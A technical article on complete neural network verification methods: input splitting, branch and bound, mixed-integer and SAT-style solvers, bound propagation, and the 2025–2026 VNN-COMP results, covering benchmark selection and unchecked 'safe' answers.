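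### Splitting the input region

A verifier can also cut the box itself and recompute every neuron's limits in each part. For the triangle network, halving the ranges of x₁ and x₂ gives four regions. Where both inputs are in the same half, the linear program's bound is 2.5. Where x₁ ≤ ½ ≤ x₂, the relaxed output is at most

(4/3)(x₂ − x₁) + 4/3 ≤ 8/3 ≈ 2.667,

and the same bound holds with x₁ and x₂ exchanged. Seven nodes are therefore enough to prove g ≤ 2.7, four fewer than with splits on the neurons.

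However, this method could never prove g ≤ 2. Any box around the point (0, 1, 0) includes inputs with x₁ > x₃ and inputs with x₁ < x₃, so the relaxation's upper bound at that point is always slightly above the true output of 2.

Splitting the box is also practical only for networks with few inputs, because halving the range of every value in a 32 × 32 colour image gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research centre CEA-List, splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ones.

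### Why the tree can double with each neuron

If a proof requires splitting on all u unstable neurons in every branch, the number of branches doubles at each level and the tree has 2^u leaves. This can happen in a network that sums the outputs of ten separate copies of the triangle network, with 30 inputs and 60 ReLUs in all. Its maximum output is 20, and the property to prove in this example is that the output is at most 20.7.

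The bound at any node is the sum of ten numbers, each 3 or 2, so it is at most 20.7 only if all ten are 2. A copy has a bound of 2 only when the splits have fixed the order of its three inputs. Every leaf therefore corresponds to one ordering in each copy, so there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, leaves. With 20 copies there would be about 4 × 10¹⁵.

A verifier that handled each independent copy separately would need only 110 nodes for ten copies, so the size of the tree depends on the method as well as the network.

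### Mixed-integer programming and satisfiability solvers

Mixed-integer programming expresses the same search as a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU with input d between l and u, and output z, gets a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ d, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ d − l(1 − δ).

These constraints force z = d when δ = 1 and z = 0 when δ = 0. If δ can be any number from 0 to 1, eliminating it from the last two constraints leaves the secant. A mixed-integer solver can therefore start from the triangle relaxation and branch on δ, which is the same as splitting on the neuron's sign. For some smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes tight limits l and u and then uses such a solver.

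NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, adapts clause learning, a technique from satisfiability solvers. It treats each neuron's state as a true-or-false variable and records combinations of states that no violation can have. For example, the third row of the table rules out any violation with x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ x₃. If the solver has also split on an unrelated neuron, this combination can come up again in both halves of the search, but the solver can skip it each time because it has recorded it.

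Marabou, another verifier, also searches for a violation by continuous optimisation. It adds up how far the neurons' values are from satisfying the ReLU equations and tries to bring that total to zero.

### Faster bounds and smaller trees

Solving a linear program at every node is slow, so α,β-CROWN uses backward bound propagation instead. Ordinary propagation takes its final maximum over the whole box, so it ignores a split such as x₁ ≥ x₂. To account for the split, β-CROWN adds a multiple β(x₁ − x₂) to the expression, with β ≥ 0. This cannot lower the expression where the condition holds, so the maximum is still a valid upper bound there. For example, the maximum of x₂ − x₁ over the cube is 1, but adding the term with β = 1 reduces the bound to 0, which is the true maximum of x₂ − x₁ where x₁ ≥ x₂.

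A graphics processor can bound thousands of subproblems at once in this way, if they fit in its memory. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* reports experiments from June 2026 in which splitting the calculation across processors cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 GB per processor, but loosened the bounds on deeper networks. Splitting only the storage of the weights leaves the bounds unchanged. This method also worked with branch and bound and completed a proof for one of the competition's large image classifiers.

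Vorobyov and Ilyushin used only two processors, so their results don't show how well either method works with many. They also found that the slopes of the relaxation take up more memory than the weights during branch and bound, so splitting the weights does not remove the main obstacle. The 27-fold advantage suggested by an early comparison was misleading because the two versions were processing different amounts of work.

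#### Cutting planes

BICCOS, a 2024 addition to α,β-CROWN, turns the results of finished branches into linear inequalities. In the triangle network, let δ₁₂ be 1 if x₁ ≥ x₂, and δ₂₃ be 1 if x₂ ≥ x₃. No violation has both variables equal to 1, so every violation satisfies δ₁₂ + δ₂₃ ≤ 1. Adding this inequality doesn't lower the bound of 3 at the root, because the relaxation allows both variables to be ½. But after a split sets δ₁₂ to 1, the inequality forces δ₂₃ to be 0, so the solver can skip the branch where δ₂₃ is 1.

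#### Input clipping

Clipping uses a bound to discard part of a region without splitting it. Suppose the threshold for the triangle network were 2.5. In the region where x₁ ≤ ½ ≤ x₂, the bound (4/3)(x₂ − x₁) + 4/3 exceeds 2.5 only if x₂ − x₁ > 0.875. Any violation there must have x₁ < 0.125 and x₂ > 0.875, which leaves a sixteenth of the region to check. Recomputing the neuron limits on this smaller box lowers the bound from 2.667 to 2.222, which is below the threshold, so the whole region is verified.

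*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the α,β-CROWN team's description of such a method, Clip-and-Verify. The team says the method can more than halve both problem size and running time when verifying the stability of neural controllers. The competition measures only whole tools, so it does not test that claim separately.

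### The competition

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chooses between machines with and without a graphics processor. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark, a set of related problems, gets 100.

In 2025, seven tools completed the competition, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. In 2026 there were 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2026.

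On the regular benchmarks of 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, proving safety in 1,982 and finding violations in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, and PyRAT third with 2,679. Vibecheck's developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

SuperSimple uses only a gradient attack and bound propagation, without splitting, so comparing it with the winner gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Some of this difference may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

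The share of problems solved varied widely between benchmarks. In the table from Ladner and colleagues below, some of the times are averages.

| Benchmark | Networks | Problems | Time per problem | Best tool's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 ReLUs, 5 inputs | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| Sentence classification (SafeNLP) | 128 ReLUs, 30 inputs | 1,080 | 20 s | 100% |
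| 3-SAT formulas (SAT ReLU) | up to 100 inputs | 100 | 100 s | 100% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | 18 | 20 min | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 200 | 100 s | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 45 | 8 min | 80% |
| Hard problems after certified training | six convolutional networks | 60 | 6 min | 63% |

The first row is good evidence of progress. When researchers first studied these 186 problems, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all of them within the time limit, although faster hardware also helped.

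The 3-SAT benchmark shows that an NP-hard problem can have many easy instances. Its networks encode random formulas with up to 100 variables, much like the networks in the hardness proofs, and four tools got all 100 answers right. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, too many to check one by one. But random formulas of this size are usually easy for modern satisfiability solvers, so the result doesn't show how the tools would perform on larger or specially constructed formulas.

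### How the choice of problems affects the results

The overall figure of 94% depends on which problems the organisers include. SafeNLP makes up almost a third of these problems, and without it the winner's share is 91%. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. Participants also propose many of the benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24.

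Some benchmark proposers remove easy problems. For CIFAR-100, the α,β-CROWN team left out images that basic backward propagation could verify. Such choices can change a verifier's score considerably, as the benchmark of hard problems after certified training shows. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it settled 95% of the 60,000 problems. He then chose 60 problems, including 18 that it had not settled. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 63% of the 60.

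In the first run, unsettled problems also left it unclear which of two CIFAR-10 networks was more robust. With each pixel allowed to change by up to 2/255, the verifier proved robustness for 66.04% of the images on the narrower network and 60.28% on the wider one, but left 6.58% and 14.33% unsettled. The true shares could therefore be as high as 72.62% and 74.61%.

Other choices make the problems easier. Developers trained several of the networks to be robust or easy to verify, and some of the input regions are tiny. In the MetaRoom benchmark, an indoor camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools settled 99 of its 100 problems.

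The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 has 138 million, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. The competition's two vision transformers have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN settled 61.5% of their problems. On the traffic-sign networks, the tools solved problems only by finding violations.

Rewriting a network can make it harder to verify as well as easier. Li and Nguyen's ReluSplitter benchmark does this by making stable neurons unstable without changing the output. For example, if a neuron always passes on an input d between 1 and 3, the network can compute the same value as

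d = 2 + ReLU(d − 2) − ReLU(2 − d),

which uses two unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 problems in this benchmark, while SuperSimple solved 43%.

### Wrong answers and unchecked proofs

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate had 955, largely because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. These counts combine wrong verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they do not show how often a tool reported an unsafe network as safe.

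Rounding errors make even counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance in the constraints, so an input could count as a violation even when the original property was true. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the constraints exactly. If its output missed the required range by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise tools that answered "safe".

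A more serious problem is that when tools disagree, the organisers accept "safe" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported all 200 problems safe, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks. But the proposers had already removed most problems where an attack could find a violation, so a program that always answered "safe" would probably have done equally well.

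SobolBox did well on some benchmarks without proving anything. It samples inputs, improves the best ones by local search, and reports "safe" if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound. The organisers still counted 204 of them as correct, and SobolBox got full marks on two benchmarks.

Ladner and colleagues list requiring a proof with every "safe" answer as a long-term goal. A branch-and-bound tree can provide one if the verifier records the splits and the dual multipliers for each leaf. A separate program can then check that the leaves cover the whole region and that each bound is valid. It would have to check six leaves for the triangle network, but about 60 million in the tree above for ten copies of that network.
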